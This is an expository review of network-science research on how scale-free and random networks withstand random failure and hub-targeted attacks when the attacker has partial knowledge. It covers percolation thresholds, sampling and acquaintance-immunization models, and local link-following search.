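# Attacks on network hubs when the attacker's map is incomplete

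## Networks, hubs and the two extremes of attack

A network consists of nodes joined in pairs by links. The nodes may be routers, power stations, people or proteins, and the links may be cables, transmission lines, friendships or chemical bindings. Since the late 1990s, network scientists have used this description to study how well very different systems hold together when some of their parts stop working. Their best-known finding is that many networks survive the loss of a great many randomly chosen nodes but fall apart when someone removes a small number of the best-connected ones. The finding about targeted removal assumes that the attacker knows which nodes are best connected. In practice, an attacker may have only a partial, local, outdated or deliberately falsified map, and researchers have separately studied how much damage such an attacker can do.

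A node's degree, written k, is the number of links it has. In some networks nearly all nodes have similar degrees. The standard example is the Erdős–Rényi random network, in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of being linked. Other networks contain hubs, nodes whose degree is far above the average. In a scale-free network, the share of nodes with degree k falls roughly as k to the power −γ. With γ = 2.5, nodes with twice as many links are between five and six times rarer, so hubs are scarce, but a large network will still have some. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, Albert, Jeong and Barabási drew one network of each type, both with 130 nodes and 215 links. The five best-connected nodes linked directly to 27% of all nodes in the evenly connected network and to more than 60% in the scale-free one.

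Most large networks have a giant component, a set of nodes that can all reach one another and that makes up a sizeable share of the whole. Removing nodes shrinks it. The critical fraction, f_c, is the share of nodes that must go before the giant component disappears. (Percolation theorists often quote the share still present at that point, which is one minus f_c.)

Physicists had a theory of this sort of collapse, percolation theory, long before they applied it to the Internet. It deals with the point at which randomly placed pieces join into a cluster that spans a whole material. *Percolation on complex networks* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) traces the theory to work on gelation in the 1940s and its name to a 1957 paper by Broadbent and Hammersley. In 2000 Albert and colleagues published their simulations of failure and attack. The same year Cohen, Erez and colleagues used percolation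 theory in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns* to explain why random failure did so little harm. They learned only after finishing the manuscript that Molloy and Reed had derived their central criterion in 1995.

### A test for the giant component

The criterion can be understood by exploring a randomly wired network. The exploration follows a link to a node, then takes every other link from that node, and repeats this at each new node. It reaches a sizeable share of the network if each new node has more than one onward link on average, because the routes multiply. With fewer than one, it soon ends.

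The average in question is not the ordinary average degree, because links lead to well-connected nodes more often than to poorly connected ones. A node with ten links sits at the end of ten times as many links as a node with one. Allowing for this, the average degree of the node at the end of a randomly chosen link is the mean of k² divided by the mean of k:

κ = ⟨k²⟩ / ⟨k⟩

The explorer arrived by one of those links, which leaves κ − 1 leading onward. A randomly wired network therefore has a giant component when κ − 1 is above 1, that is, when κ is above 2.

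Two small cases from Gross and Barth's *Network Robustness Revisited* show how the test distinguishes networks with the same average degree. If every node has exactly three links, κ is 3 and each node reached along a link offers two onward links. If three quarters of the nodes have one link and one quarter have nine, the average degree is still 3, but κ is 7 and a node reached along a link offers six onward links on average.

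Random failure fits into the same count. If a fraction f of the nodes fails at random, each onward link has a chance of 1 − f of leading to a working node, so the average number of useful onward links drops to (κ − 1)(1 − f). The giant component disappears when this reaches 1, which gives

f_c = 1 − 1/(κ − 1)

The value of f_c is one half for the network in which every node has three links, and five sixths (about 83%) for the uneven network.

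Vaccination uses the same mathematics, because an immune person cannot pass on an infection and so counts as a removed node in the network of contacts. A campaign stops an epidemic once each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Epidemiologists looking for the people with the most contacts therefore face the same search problem as attackers looking for hubs.

The formula depends on nodes being connected at random, given their degrees. Gross and Barth note that one can build networks that pass the test by a wide margin but have no giant component, and others that fail it but have one. They still regard it as a reasonable guide for many real networks, but it can be inaccurate when geography shapes the links, nodes form tight clusters, or hubs tend to link to other hubs.

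### Random failure and full-knowledge attack

In a scale-free network with γ between 2 and 3, the mean of k settles at a fixed value as the network grows, while the mean of k² keeps rising because each hub contributes the square of its degree. So κ rises without limit, and f_c for random failure approaches 1. Cohen and colleagues worked this out for γ = 2.5, roughly the value researchers had measured for the Internet. With that γ, the largest hub in a network of a million nodes has about 10,000 links, κ is around 100, and about 99% of the nodes have to fail before the giant component disappears. The threshold is so high because a random failure nearly always removes one of the many nodes with few links, which cuts off hardly any others.

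A network can keep a giant component and still work poorly. In *Parameters Affecting the Resilience of Scale-Free Networks to Random Failures*, Link, LaViolette and colleagues studied finite networks with an Internet-like spread of degrees and a minimum degree of 1. When half the nodes failed, only about 25% of the survivors were still in the giant component, and when more than 90% failed, there was no giant component. Gross and Barth compare uneven networks to foam, which sheds pieces at a touch but is tedious to destroy completely, and even networks to glass, which resists light blows and then shatters. In their uneven example, about 19% of the nodes are outside the giant component before any fail.

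The full-knowledge attack is the opposite extreme from random failure. The attacker removes nodes in exact order of degree, starting with the largest hub. Albert and colleagues simulated this attack on a scale-free model with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links and found a threshold f_c of about 0.18. The threshold was about 0.03 on a map of 6,209 of the separately run networks that make up the Internet, and 0.067 on a sample of the World Wide Web with 325,729 pages. Damage began before the threshold. Removing the best-connected 2.5% of nodes from the Internet map more than tripled the average shortest route between two nodes, whereas removing 2.5% at random left it unchanged.

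In that paper, Albert and colleagues gave f_c as 0.28 for their evenly connected network and described failure and attack as having much the same effect. But a random network with an average degree of 4 has κ = 5, so the formula above puts its threshold for random failure at 0.75. The 0.28 therefore cannot be a random-failure threshold and, like the 0.18 for the scale-free model, should be read as a result of attack.

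A year later, *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack*, by Cohen, Erez and colleagues, gave the theory of the attack. Removing the hubs lowers κ by capping the largest degree left in the network, and it also strips the surviving nodes of their links to hubs. With γ = 2.5, the removed hubs' share of all link ends is the cube root of their share of the nodes, so the top 1% of nodes hold about 22% of the link ends. If the minimum degree is 1, the equations put f_c at about 5.6%. At that point the surviving nodes have lost 38% of their links, and none of them started with more than about seven. Their original degrees give a κ of only 2.6, which is too low for the network to withstand that loss.

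"A few per cent" is therefore a fair summary for sparse scale-free networks, but not for all scale-free networks. The same equations with a minimum degree of 2 give a threshold of about 20%. Barabási's *Network Science* lists thresholds for ten real networks, eight of which appear below. Each threshold marks the point at which the giant component falls under 1% of its original size.

| Network | f_c, random failure | f_c, removal in order of degree |
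|---|---|---|
| Email | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| Protein interactions | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| World Wide Web | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Internet (routers) | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Power grid | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Scientific collaboration | 0.92 | 0.27 |
| Film actors | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Scientific citations | 0.96 | 0.76 |

The gap between the columns is wide for email and narrow for citations. In the actor and citation networks, the average node has many links, and an attacker with a perfect list would still have to remove more than half of the nodes. The power grid has no very large hubs, and it withstands random failure less well than the others. The Internet's attack threshold of 0.16 is five times the figure from 2000, which mainly shows that "the Internet" can mean a map of routers or a map of the organisations that run them. The choice of 1% also affects the thresholds. *Robustness and resilience of complex networks*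 (Artime, Grassia and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers have stopped at 1%, 10%, 18% and even 80% of the original size, so thresholds from different papers are not always comparable.

### When degree is the wrong thing to know

Degree counts a node's own links, so it can miss nodes that matter because of their position in the network. Betweenness is meant to identify those nodes. It measures the share of the shortest paths between every pair of other nodes that pass through a given node.

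In an example network, there are two groups of six nodes, and every node is linked to the other five in its group. The only connection between the groups is a thirteenth node, B, which links to two nodes in each. B has degree 4, its four neighbours have degree 6 and the other eight nodes have degree 5, so B ranks last by degree. But every path between the groups runs through B, so it lies between 36 of the 66 pairs of other nodes, a betweenness of 55%. Each of its neighbours scores 21%, and the other eight nodes score zero. B is also the only node whose removal alone splits the network. An attacker who removed nodes in order of degree would start with B's neighbours and need two or three removals to separate the groups, depending on which neighbours went first.

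The κ test works no better than the ranking here. For these thirteen nodes, κ is about 5.3. In a randomly wired network, that would mean about three quarters of the nodes had to fail before the network broke apart. In this network, removing one well-chosen node is enough, because the wiring is far from random.

In *Attack vulnerability of complex networks*, Holme, Kim and colleagues compared attacks by degree with attacks by betweenness on model networks and on two real ones, a set of scientific collaborations and a map of Internet traffic. They ran each attack twice, once with a ranking fixed at the outset and once with a ranking recalculated after every removal. Recalculating often did more damage because each removal changes which nodes matter most, but the attacker then needs an up-to-date picture of the network throughout. Attacking by betweenness also requires more information than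 attacking by degree, because an attacker can learn a node's degree by inspecting that node alone but needs the whole map to calculate its betweenness.

Even a complete and current map does not by itself give an attacker the best plan. Dismantling a network means finding the smallest set of nodes whose removal breaks it into small pieces. The number of combinations to check grows so fast with network size that Artime and colleagues put it at about 10¹⁵ for only 50 nodes. Removing nodes in order of degree is a workable shortcut, so "full knowledge" here means a correct ranking by degree, not a perfect attack.

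### What an attacker may not know

Most simulated attacks in this literature start from a correct list of the hubs. Network Science states that removing hubs in order "assumes a detailed knowledge of the network topology". Real attackers can lack this knowledge in different ways, as can health officials deciding whom to vaccinate.

Attackers may know every node but have only a rough idea of which ones have the most links, so they hit hubs more often than chance would but still miss some. They may have no list at all and see only the nodes they have already reached and those nodes' neighbours. Or they may have a full map with accidental errors, such as unrecorded links, links that no longer exist, or one node entered twice under different names. These errors occur wherever the survey was weak. Defenders can also cause errors deliberately, and choose where they occur, by disguising a hub or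 adding links to make ordinary nodes look important.

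## How much a little knowledge of the hubs adds

Physicists have built two simple models of an attacker who has only a rough idea of where the hubs are. Each has one setting that ranges from random failure to full-knowledge attack. As the attacker's knowledge increases, f_c falls in both models, and most of the drop happens while the attacker still knows little about the hubs.

### Drawing nodes with a preference for hubs

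In *Stability and topology of scale-free networks under attack and defense strategies* (2005), Gallos, Cohen and colleagues modelled an attacker who picks nodes one at a time. The chance of picking a node with k links is proportional to k^α, so α sets how strongly the attacker favours hubs. With α = 0 every node is equally likely to be picked, which is random failure. With α = 1 a node with 100 links is 100 times as likely to be picked as a node with one link, and with α = 2 it is 10,000 times as likely. As α grows without limit, the attacker takes nodes in exact order of degree, highest first.

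Gallos and colleagues let α combine what the attacker knows with how easily each kind of node fails, so it can also be negative. They suggest that the people with the most links in terrorist or mafia networks are less well known and so harder to remove. Their other example is a university computer network in which the main routers, with hundreds of connections, are out of action about a tenth as often as the machines at the edge, which corresponds to an α of about −1/2.

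The mathematics starts with the chance that a node survives. In any one draw, a node comes up with a probability equal to its own tickets divided by everyone's tickets, which is k^α / (N⟨k^α⟩), where N is the number of nodes and ⟨k^α⟩ is the average number of tickets per node. To survive d draws, the node has to escape every one of them. The chance of that is very nearly

ρ(k) = exp(−q k^α), with q = d / (N⟨k^α⟩)

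The number q measures how far the attack has gone. With α = 1, nodes with more links are much less likely to remain. If nodes with one link still have a 90% chance of being present, nodes with ten links have a 35% chance (0.9 to the power 10) and nodes with 100 links have about a 0.003% chance.

The test for a giant component needs only a small change to take this into account: the average number of onward links must count only the nodes that have survived. With P(k) as the share of nodes with k links, the network collapses when that average falls to 1:

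Σ P(k) k(k − 1) exp(−q_c k^α) / ⟨k⟩ = 1

When α = 0, the exponential is the same for every node and the condition turns back into the formula for random failure. For any other α, a computer can solve it for q_c, the value of q at collapse. The share of nodes that the attacker has removed by then is

f_c = 1 − Σ P(k) exp(−q_c k^α)

The preprint omits the "1 −" from this last equation, so the printed version gives the share of nodes that survive. But the thresholds the preprint reports are shares of nodes removed.

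These equations show why even a weak preference for hubs matters in a large scale-free network. Random failure leaves enough very large hubs to keep f_c close to 1. If α is even slightly above zero, a node's chance of survival falls towards zero as its degree rises, so the largest hubs disappear. The mean of k² then approaches a fixed value as the network grows, and f_c drops below 1.

### From one draw in a hundred to one in five

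Because α is hard to picture, Gallos and colleagues also calculated w, the chance that a draw hits one of the n best-connected nodes. In a scale-free network, the node ranked r by degree has a degree roughly proportional to r^(−1/(γ−1)), so it holds a number of tickets proportional to r^(−α/(γ−1)). Adding up the tickets of the top n nodes and dividing by the total gives, for α below γ − 1,

w = (n/N)^(1 − α/(γ−1))

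For γ = 2.5 and α = 1, the exponent is 1 − 1/1.5, or one third. The cube root of 0.01 is about 0.215, so roughly one draw in five hits the most connected 1% of nodes, compared with one in a hundred under random failure. This probability equals those nodes' share of all link ends, because drawing a node with α = 1 is equivalent to following a random link to one of its ends.

With these settings, Gallos and colleagues found that f_c falls from 1 to about 0.25, and with full knowledge to close to 0.07. The figures below come from solving their two equations for γ = 2.5 and a minimum degree of 1, treating degree as continuous. The middle column assumes a million nodes.

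| α | Chance that the first draw hits the top 1% | f_c |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random failure) | 1% | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 2% | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.48 |
| 1 | 21% | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 67% | 0.16 |
| 2 | 96% | 0.11 |
| 4 | almost 100% | 0.07 |
| Exact order of degree | 100% | 0.06 |

An attacker whose first draw has a 5% chance of hitting a top hub needs to remove only about half the nodes to break up the network. The paper's 0.07 figure for full knowledge matches α = 4, the strongest preference in its simulations.

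Gallos and colleagues also report that f_c stops falling once α passes γ − 1, which is 1.5 in this example. Beyond that point, the few largest hubs are so likely to be chosen that the attacker almost certainly starts with them. They conclude that this much knowledge is enough to destroy the network as efficiently as possible. Their equations support a weaker claim, since the threshold at α = 1.5 is still 0.16, almost three times the threshold for removal in exact order. The network collapses only when nearly every node with more than about seven links has been removed, so the attacker must find the smaller hubs as well as the largest ones. Reliably choosing a node with ten links over one with three takes a much larger α than choosing a node with ten thousand links over one with three.

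The values of f_c also depend on whether the model treats degree as continuous or as a whole number. With whole-number degrees, about three quarters of nodes have a single link, and the equations give an f_c of about 0.14 for α = 1 and 0.02 for exact order. The partly informed attacker then has to remove about eight times as many nodes as the fully informed one, compared with between four and five times in the continuous version. Partial knowledge brings f_c most of the way down from 1 in both versions, but how close it comes to full knowledge is less certain than the figures 0.25 and 0.07 suggest.

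Gallos and colleagues checked their equations on simulated networks of a million nodes, mostly with 100 to 300 networks for each setting, and found excellent agreement. They wired the networks at random and counted a network as broken once κ fell below 2, without measuring the giant component directly. The agreement therefore confirms the algebra, but it is little evidence that the equations hold for networks whose wiring is far from random.

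They also measured route lengths at the moment of collapse. For every positive α they tried, the average shortest route within the largest remaining piece grew as the square root of the number of nodes in it, as theory predicts for a full-knowledge attack. A piece 100 times larger therefore has routes ten times longer. In an intact network, routes grow far more slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the size or less. For γ above 3, random failure and attacks that mostly spare hubs followed a different rule (for γ between 2 and 3, the simulations were inconclusive). A weakly informed attacker thus takes longer to break the network than a fully informed one, but leaves it in much the same state, with long detours between the nodes that can still reach each other.

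### Looking at a few nodes at a time

The second model replaces the lottery with small samples. In *Efficient network immunization under limited knowledge* (2020), Liu, Sanhedrai and colleagues describe a vaccination team that samples n people at random, learns how many contacts each has, and immunises the one with the most. The team then draws a new sample from the people it has not yet immunised. The paper gives the example of testers who stop a few shoppers entering a supermarket and ask how many people each one lives or works with. If an attacker chose targets this way, n = 1 would amount to random failure, and sampling the whole network to a full-knowledge attack.

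Order statistics, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample, describes each step. Let F(k) be the share of nodes with k links or fewer. All n nodes in a sample have at most k links with probability F(k)^n, so the best-connected node in the sample has exactly k links with probability

F(k)^n − F(k − 1)^n

Each removal changes the mix of nodes that remain. On average it lowers the number of nodes with k links or fewer by F(k)^n, using the current value of F(k). Liu and colleagues turned this into a differential equation with an exact solution. After the team has removed a share f of the nodes, the share of survivors with k links or fewer is

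F_f(k) = [1 + (F(k)^(1−n) − 1)(1 − f)^(n−1)]^(−1/(n−1))

where F(k) on the right is the original share. At f = 0 this gives back F(k). When n is very large it becomes F(k)/(1 − f), capped at 1, which means that the attacker has simply cut off the top of the degree ranking.

One consequence is easy to derive without the formula. The attacker removes the best-connected node in the network the first time it turns up in a sample. When R nodes are left, it turns up in the next sample with probability n/R. As the number of remaining nodes shrinks from N to (1 − f)N, its chances of escaping each sample multiply together to give

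(1 − f)^n

After an attacker has removed 20% of the nodes at random (n = 1), the top hub has an 80% chance of remaining. If the attacker samples two nodes at a time, the chance is 64%, and with samples of ten it is about 11%.

The collapse condition is the same as before, applied to the degrees of the surviving nodes. The thresholds below come from solving it for two kinds of network, which Liu and colleagues also simulated with a million nodes each. One is an evenly connected Erdős–Rényi network with an average degree of 4, and the other is a scale-free network with γ = 2.5 and degrees between 2 and 1,000, again treating degree as continuous.

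| Nodes in each sample (n) | f_c, evenly connected | f_c, scale-free |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (random failure) | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| All nodes | 0.36 | 0.21 |

Liu and colleagues' main result is that a sample of ten does almost as well as a complete list in the evenly connected network. They add that scale-free networks need "slightly higher" values of n. At n = 10, the attacker in the right-hand column still has to remove nearly twice as many nodes as a fully informed one, although sampling has closed about four fifths of the gap between random failure and full knowledge. Liu and colleagues also worked out that the remaining gap at first shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so doubling the sample roughly halves it, and then shrinks exponentially for larger samples.

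In scale-free networks with γ between 2 and 3, an attack with fixed n also becomes less effective as the network grows. The chance that a top hub survives, (1 − f)^n, does not depend on the hub's size, so a fixed share of the largest hubs remains. Because the largest hubs have more links in larger networks, the mean of k² among the surviving nodes keeps rising, and the threshold f_c rises back towards 1. Liu and colleagues found that the share of nodes still present at collapse, 1 − f_c, falls roughly in proportion to N^(−δ/n), where δ = (3 − γ)/2. For γ = 2.5 and a million nodes, this factor is about 0.03 with n = 1 and 0.71 with n = 10.

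To keep the threshold from drifting back to 1, n has to grow in proportion to log N, so a network of a billion nodes needs samples only one and a half times as large as a network of a million. In the lottery model, by contrast, even a very small positive α is enough for a network of any size, because the chance of drawing a hub rises with its degree. A random sample is no more likely to contain a large hub than a small node, so the attacker can recognise a hub only if it happens to be in the sample.

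Liu and colleagues also tested the method on six real networks. Two were maps of the Internet's separately run networks, and the others were a friendship network, the reply network of a news-sharing site, a file-sharing network and a network from scientific computing. They ran the attack 200 times on each and took the collapse to be the point where the second-largest piece was biggest. The thresholds were generally consistent with the theory, and samples of about ten were again very effective. These tests are better evidence than the simulations because real networks aren't wired at random, but six networks are too few to show which kinds of wiring would make the result fail.

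### Why the first step helps most

A little knowledge helps the attacker so much because of how a giant component holds together. A node of degree k contributes k(k − 1) to the sum that determines whether the network collapses, so a node with 100 links contributes 9,900, as much as 1,650 nodes with three links each. Removing the few most connected nodes therefore does far more damage than removing the same number of others, and even a crude method can find them because they have so many more links than the rest. Further knowledge mainly helps the attacker rank nodes of middling degree, where mistakes matter little.

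Sampling more nodes also has diminishing returns. On average, a node picked at random lies halfway down the ranking, the better of two lies a third of the way down, and the best of ten lies one eleventh of the way down. Adding a second node improves the average position by 17 percentage points, while adding an eleventh improves it by less than one.

In the evenly connected network above, the second node in the sample lowers f_c by about 16 percentage points and the third by 8. In the scale-free network, the second and third nodes each lower it by about 12 points, so the curve stays steep for longer. Shang (2021), in *Generalized k-cores of networks under attack with limited knowledge*, found a similar pattern with a different measure of damage. The generalized k-core is what remains of a network after repeatedly removing every node with fewer than k links, together with its neighbours. The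 step from n = 1 to n = 2 changed the robustness of this core more than any later step, whether the attacker removed the best-connected or the least connected node in each sample.

### Why both models are generous to the attacker

The parameter w is the chance that a single draw lands on one of the top 1% of nodes, so w = 0.2 does not mean that the attacker knows a fifth of the hubs. The lottery contains every hub, and a hub missed in one draw will probably be drawn later because it has many tickets. For γ = 2.5 and α = 1, the attacker has removed about 98% of the top 1% of nodes by the time the network collapses. The attacker's ignorance leads to wasted removals, since only about one in 25 hits a node in the top 1%. The model therefore measures how many removals it takes to find nearly all the hubs by an inefficient method, and does not show what happens to an attacker who never finds most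 of them.

The attacker learns even more in the sampling model, where the chance that a given node never turns up in a sample is also (1 − f)^n. With n = 10, both networks in the second table collapse when f is just under 0.4. By then the attacker has inspected about 99% of the nodes at least once, making nearly four inspections per node on average. An attacker who recorded the results could have made a complete list and carried out the full-knowledge attack with only one inspection per node.

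This model therefore limits the attacker's memory and coordination, not access to the network. Liu and colleagues describe the result for scale-free networks as showing the value of knowing roughly log N nodes, but that is the number observed for each removal. The result is still useful for vaccination, where many small teams may work without a shared register. It does not mean that an attacker who surveys only ten or fourteen nodes in total has learned enough to bring down a network of a million.

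Both models also leave out the case where a hub is absent from the attacker's map. *On Intentional Attacks and Protections in Complex Communication Networks* reports that missing one big hub can make an attack much less effective.

The second generous assumption is that the attacker reads degrees correctly. Gallos and colleagues calculate the number of tickets from each node's true degree. In the sampling model, an inspection always reveals how many links a node originally had. Liu and colleagues allow for only one kind of outdated information. The immunising team in their model does not subtract contacts who have since been immunised because, they argue, people are unlikely to know about a neighbour's recent vaccination. They also considered a team that learns some of the links of a sampled node's neighbours, but this did not change the main results.

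Rosenblatt, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Immunization strategies in networks with missing data*, tested how gaps in network data affect vaccination strategies. Choosing people by their recorded degree remained the best strategy in most cases. It fell behind strategies that rely on chance, such as vaccinating a random acquaintance of a random person, only at very high levels of missing data. This suggests that ranking by degree can work even when a good deal of information is missing, at least when the aim is to limit an outbreak.

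### Later versions of the sampling model

Since 2020, researchers have changed the assumptions of the sampling model one at a time, and several of the changes make knowledge less useful. In the original model, a removed node stays removed. In *Immunization of networks with limited knowledge and temporary immunity*, Shang (2021) gave each immunised node a chance of losing its protection later, and concluded that greater knowledge may then be less effective than expected against some epidemics, such as COVID-19. The same would apply to an attacker whose targets come back into service.

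Another assumption is that the attacker can remove any node it finds. Dong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Network resilience of non-hub nodes failure under memory and non-memory based attacks* that hubs are often well protected and out of reach, so they studied attacks on the other nodes by attackers with limited information. They also distinguished between attackers who remember which nodes have already failed and attackers who may strike the same node again. In the sampling model, an attacker without memory would waste a strike every time a removed hub came up as the best node in a sample.

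When nodes in one network rely on nodes in another, where an attack falls can matter more than how well the attacker knows the hubs. *Percolation of interdependent networks with limited knowledge* (2022) applies the sampling attack to two such networks, or layers, and finds that random failure in both can do more harm than a fully informed attack on one. For a fixed total amount of knowledge, an attacker tends to do the most damage by dividing it evenly between the layers.

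An attacker may also see traits other than degree, such as a person's age or how often an account posts. Artime and De Domenico (2021), in *Percolation on feature-enriched interconnected systems*, developed a theory for removing nodes according to a visible trait and examined how such traits relate to degree in real networks. Among company directors, average age did not vary with the number of boards they sat on. Wikipedia articles with more hyperlinks tended to have more individual editors. In a two-week sample of Twitter messages from the COVID-19 pandemic, accounts with more followers tended to post fewer fake news items.

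These three cases correspond roughly to a zero, a positive and a negative α. When the trait is independent of degree, Artime and De Domenico derive the same collapse condition as for removing an equal share of nodes at random. An attacker who chose directors by age would therefore do no better than one who chose at random, while an attacker who chose Wikipedia articles by their number of editors would have some of the advantage of knowing the hubs. Removing the accounts that posted the most fake news would tend to leave the largest accounts in place.

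All of these models start with a finished network. Gong and Samorodnitsky (2026), in *How Robust is Scale-Free Structure?*, studied a network that is still growing, where new links tend to attach to well-connected nodes. At each step the attacker has some probability, which they call the attacker's skill, of preventing a new link and deleting an existing one instead, with a preference for links to well-connected nodes. Below a critical level of skill, the network keeps its scale-free structure, although its largest hubs become rarer, and above that level the structure disappears. Skill measures how often the attacker succeeds, not how much the attacker knows, and losing the scale-free structure is not the same as losing the giant component. Even so, the critical level contrasts with the lottery model, in which any preference for hubs lowers the threshold of a large scale-free network. A weak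 attacker may not be able to offset the new links that a growing network keeps adding to its hubs.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Acquaintance immunization with limited knowledge of network structure*, still chose the best-connected of n nodes, but drew those nodes from the acquaintances of one randomly chosen person instead of from the whole population. This is the variant closest to what an attacker on the ground can do. It worked better than immunising people at random or immunising a single random acquaintance.

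## Finding hubs by following links

An attacker without a list of nodes cannot rank or sample them, but one who has reached a single node can often see which others it links to and move on to those. Following links in this way can be enough to find the hubs because, as the first section explained, links tend to lead to well-connected nodes.

### Why a neighbour has more links

If P(k) is the share of nodes with k links, the node at the end of a randomly chosen link has k links with probability

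k P(k) / ⟨k⟩

In the uneven network from the first section, three quarters of the nodes have one link and one quarter have nine. Among 100 such nodes, the 25 hubs hold 225 of the 300 link ends. Following a random link therefore leads to a hub 75% of the time, compared with 25% for picking a node at random. The sociologist Feld described this effect among friends in 1991. It is now known as the friendship paradox, because people's friends have, on average, more friends than they do.

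Picking a random node and then one of its neighbours gives the same odds of finding a hub as picking one end of a random link, but only if the wiring is random. In a star of 100 nodes, where 99 nodes link only to the centre, the end of a random link is the centre half the time, while the neighbour of a random node is the centre 99 times out of 100. Where hubs mostly link to other hubs, the neighbour of a random node is less likely to be a hub than the end of a random link, because most nodes have neighbours with few links.

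### Asking for a name

*Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations* (Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham, 2003) used this effect in a vaccination method called acquaintance immunization. A health worker picks a person at random, asks for the name of one contact, and vaccinates the contact instead of the person, without having to count anyone's contacts.

Let p be the number of questions asked per person in the population. A neighbour with k links answers about p questions and names any particular contact with probability 1/k each time, so the chance of never naming that contact is about e^(−p/k). Averaging this over the degrees that neighbours have gives ν, the chance that any one neighbour never names a given person. Someone with k links has k neighbours who might do so, and escapes vaccination with probability

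ν^k

This has the same form as survival in the lottery model with α = 1, where the chance of being picked is proportional to degree. The thresholds are also similar. For scale-free networks with γ between 2 and 3, Cohen and colleagues found that f_c is about 0.25, compared with 1 under random vaccination. Solving their equations for γ = 2.5, with a minimum degree of 1 and degree treated as continuous, gives f_c = 0.26 and ν = 0.87 at the point of collapse. A node with one link then has an 87% chance of remaining, a node with ten links 24%, and a node with 100 links less than one in a million.

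The method needs more questions than vaccinations, because several people may name the same contact. The same calculation gives about 45 questions per 100 people. A footnote in the paper gives 81, or about 40 if each person names more than one contact, possibly because it uses different settings. The paper also considers vaccinating only people whom at least two others have named, which lowers f_c further.

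Cohen and colleagues argue that people are less likely to manipulate this method than one that relies on their estimates of how many contacts they have. They also suggest applying it to terrorist networks by focusing on people whom another member names.

### Choosing among the neighbours

People usually know more about their contacts than just their names. Holme, in *Efficient local strategies for vaccination and network attack*, assumed that they can also judge which contacts have the most links and which contacts know each other. Two rules use this information. One removes the best-connected neighbour of a random node. The other removes the neighbour with the most links leading outside that node's neighbourhood, which avoids removing several members of the same close circle.

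Holme compared these two rules with random removal and with removing a random neighbour, on three real networks and three models. The real networks were 58,342 scientists linked by joint preprints, a karate club of 34 people and a group of 67 prisoners. The two rules did best on five of the six networks. On the scientists' network, the outward-looking rule was more than twice as efficient as any other when 25% to 40% of the nodes were removed. If people know too little about their contacts to apply either rule, both amount to removing a random neighbour, so Holme expects them to do no worse than that rule.

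Holme also tried a chained version of each neighbour rule, in which the next target is a neighbour of the node just removed rather than of a new random node. An attack that has to spread from node to node works this way. The paper is inconsistent about whether chaining helps. In its results section, the chained rules do much better on two of the model networks, but its conclusions describe them as better on real networks and worse on models.

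Holme's tests on rewired copies of the scientists' network gave clearer results. Chaining did worse when many of a node's neighbours were also linked to each other, possibly because the chain got stuck in one part of the network. It also did worse when hubs tended strongly to link to other hubs. Holme says this is because the chain removed the hubs but left strings of poorly connected nodes in place. On the sixth network, a ring with a few random shortcuts, the chained rules did worse than random removal.

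### Attacks that spread

Xiao, Xiao and Cheng, in *Tolerance of Intentional Attacks in Complex Communication Networks*, simulated attackers who can strike only the neighbours of nodes they have already brought down. They used a scale-free model with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links, and a January 2000 map of 6,470 of the separately run networks that make up the Internet. They counted a network as collapsed once its largest piece held at most 5% of the original nodes.

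They tested three kinds of attack. The greedy attack disables the best-connected neighbour of the last node it disabled, or a random node if that node has no working neighbours. The coordinated attack disables the best-connected node among the neighbours of all the disabled nodes. The thresholded attack disables the best-connected neighbour of each disabled node, but only if that neighbour has more links than a set minimum. It can therefore disable many nodes in one step, without comparing targets across the whole attack.

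The greedy attack worked poorly as a way of breaking up the network, because the last node to fall often had no hubs next to it and the attacker had to spend strikes on minor nodes. It still lengthened routes quickly. The coordinated attack nearly matched an attacker with full knowledge. The results for the thresholded attack depended on the minimum:

| Attack | f_c, 10,000-node model | f_c, Internet map |
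|---|---|---|
| Random failure | 72% | 80% |
| Removal in order of degree | 14% | 2.7% |
| Thresholded, more than 4 links | 15% | 4.8% |
| Thresholded, more than 10 links | Stalls after 17 steps | 2.9% |

Xiao and colleagues attribute the success on the Internet map to the hubs' links to each other. If the best-connected nodes form a connected network of their own, an attack can move from hub to hub while hitting few minor nodes.

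The attack stalls on the model network because too few nodes have more than ten links. Only about 4.5% do in a model of this type, and even an attacker with a perfect list must remove 14% of nodes to break the network up. With a minimum of four links, about 20% of nodes qualify, which is enough. On the Internet map, roughly the top 4% of nodes have ten links or more and the network collapses after losing less than 3%, so the higher minimum leaves enough targets. A lower minimum wastes strikes on minor nodes there, although the attack takes fewer steps.

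The earlier version of the work, *On Intentional Attacks and Protections in Complex Communication Networks*, let each fallen node bring down every neighbour above the minimum instead of only the best-connected one. The results were almost identical, with 16% instead of 15% in one case.

In the simulations, every strike succeeds, attackers can read the degree of each neighbour, and defenders do not respond. Xiao and colleagues do point out that the network breaks up slowly at first and then very quickly, so defenders need to stop the attack early. The simulations use only one real map and one model, so they are weak evidence for the paper's broader claim that hubs form a connected network in most complex networks.

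### When following links is certain to work

Computer scientists have proved that a local search finds the hubs in preferential-attachment networks. In these networks, nodes arrive one at a time, and each links to m existing nodes, favouring those that already have many links. The oldest nodes have had the most time to collect links, so they are usually the hubs.

*The Power of Local Information in Social Networks* (Borgs, Brautbar and colleagues, 2012) studies a search that starts at any node and keeps a list of the nodes it has visited. At each step, it adds the best-connected neighbour of any node on the list, much as in the coordinated attack. Borgs and colleagues proved that, with a probability that approaches 1 as the network grows, the search reaches the oldest node within on the order of log⁴ n steps, where n is the number of nodes. By then it has also found a node with at least 1/log²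 n times as many links as the largest hub.

The difficulty in the proof is that a search that always moves to the best-connected visible node can reach a hub whose other neighbours all have few links. It must then visit some of these poorly connected nodes before it makes progress again. This cannot last long if a path of well-connected nodes leads from a visited node to the oldest nodes. The next unvisited node on that path is always visible, so the search never has to move to a node with fewer links than that one.

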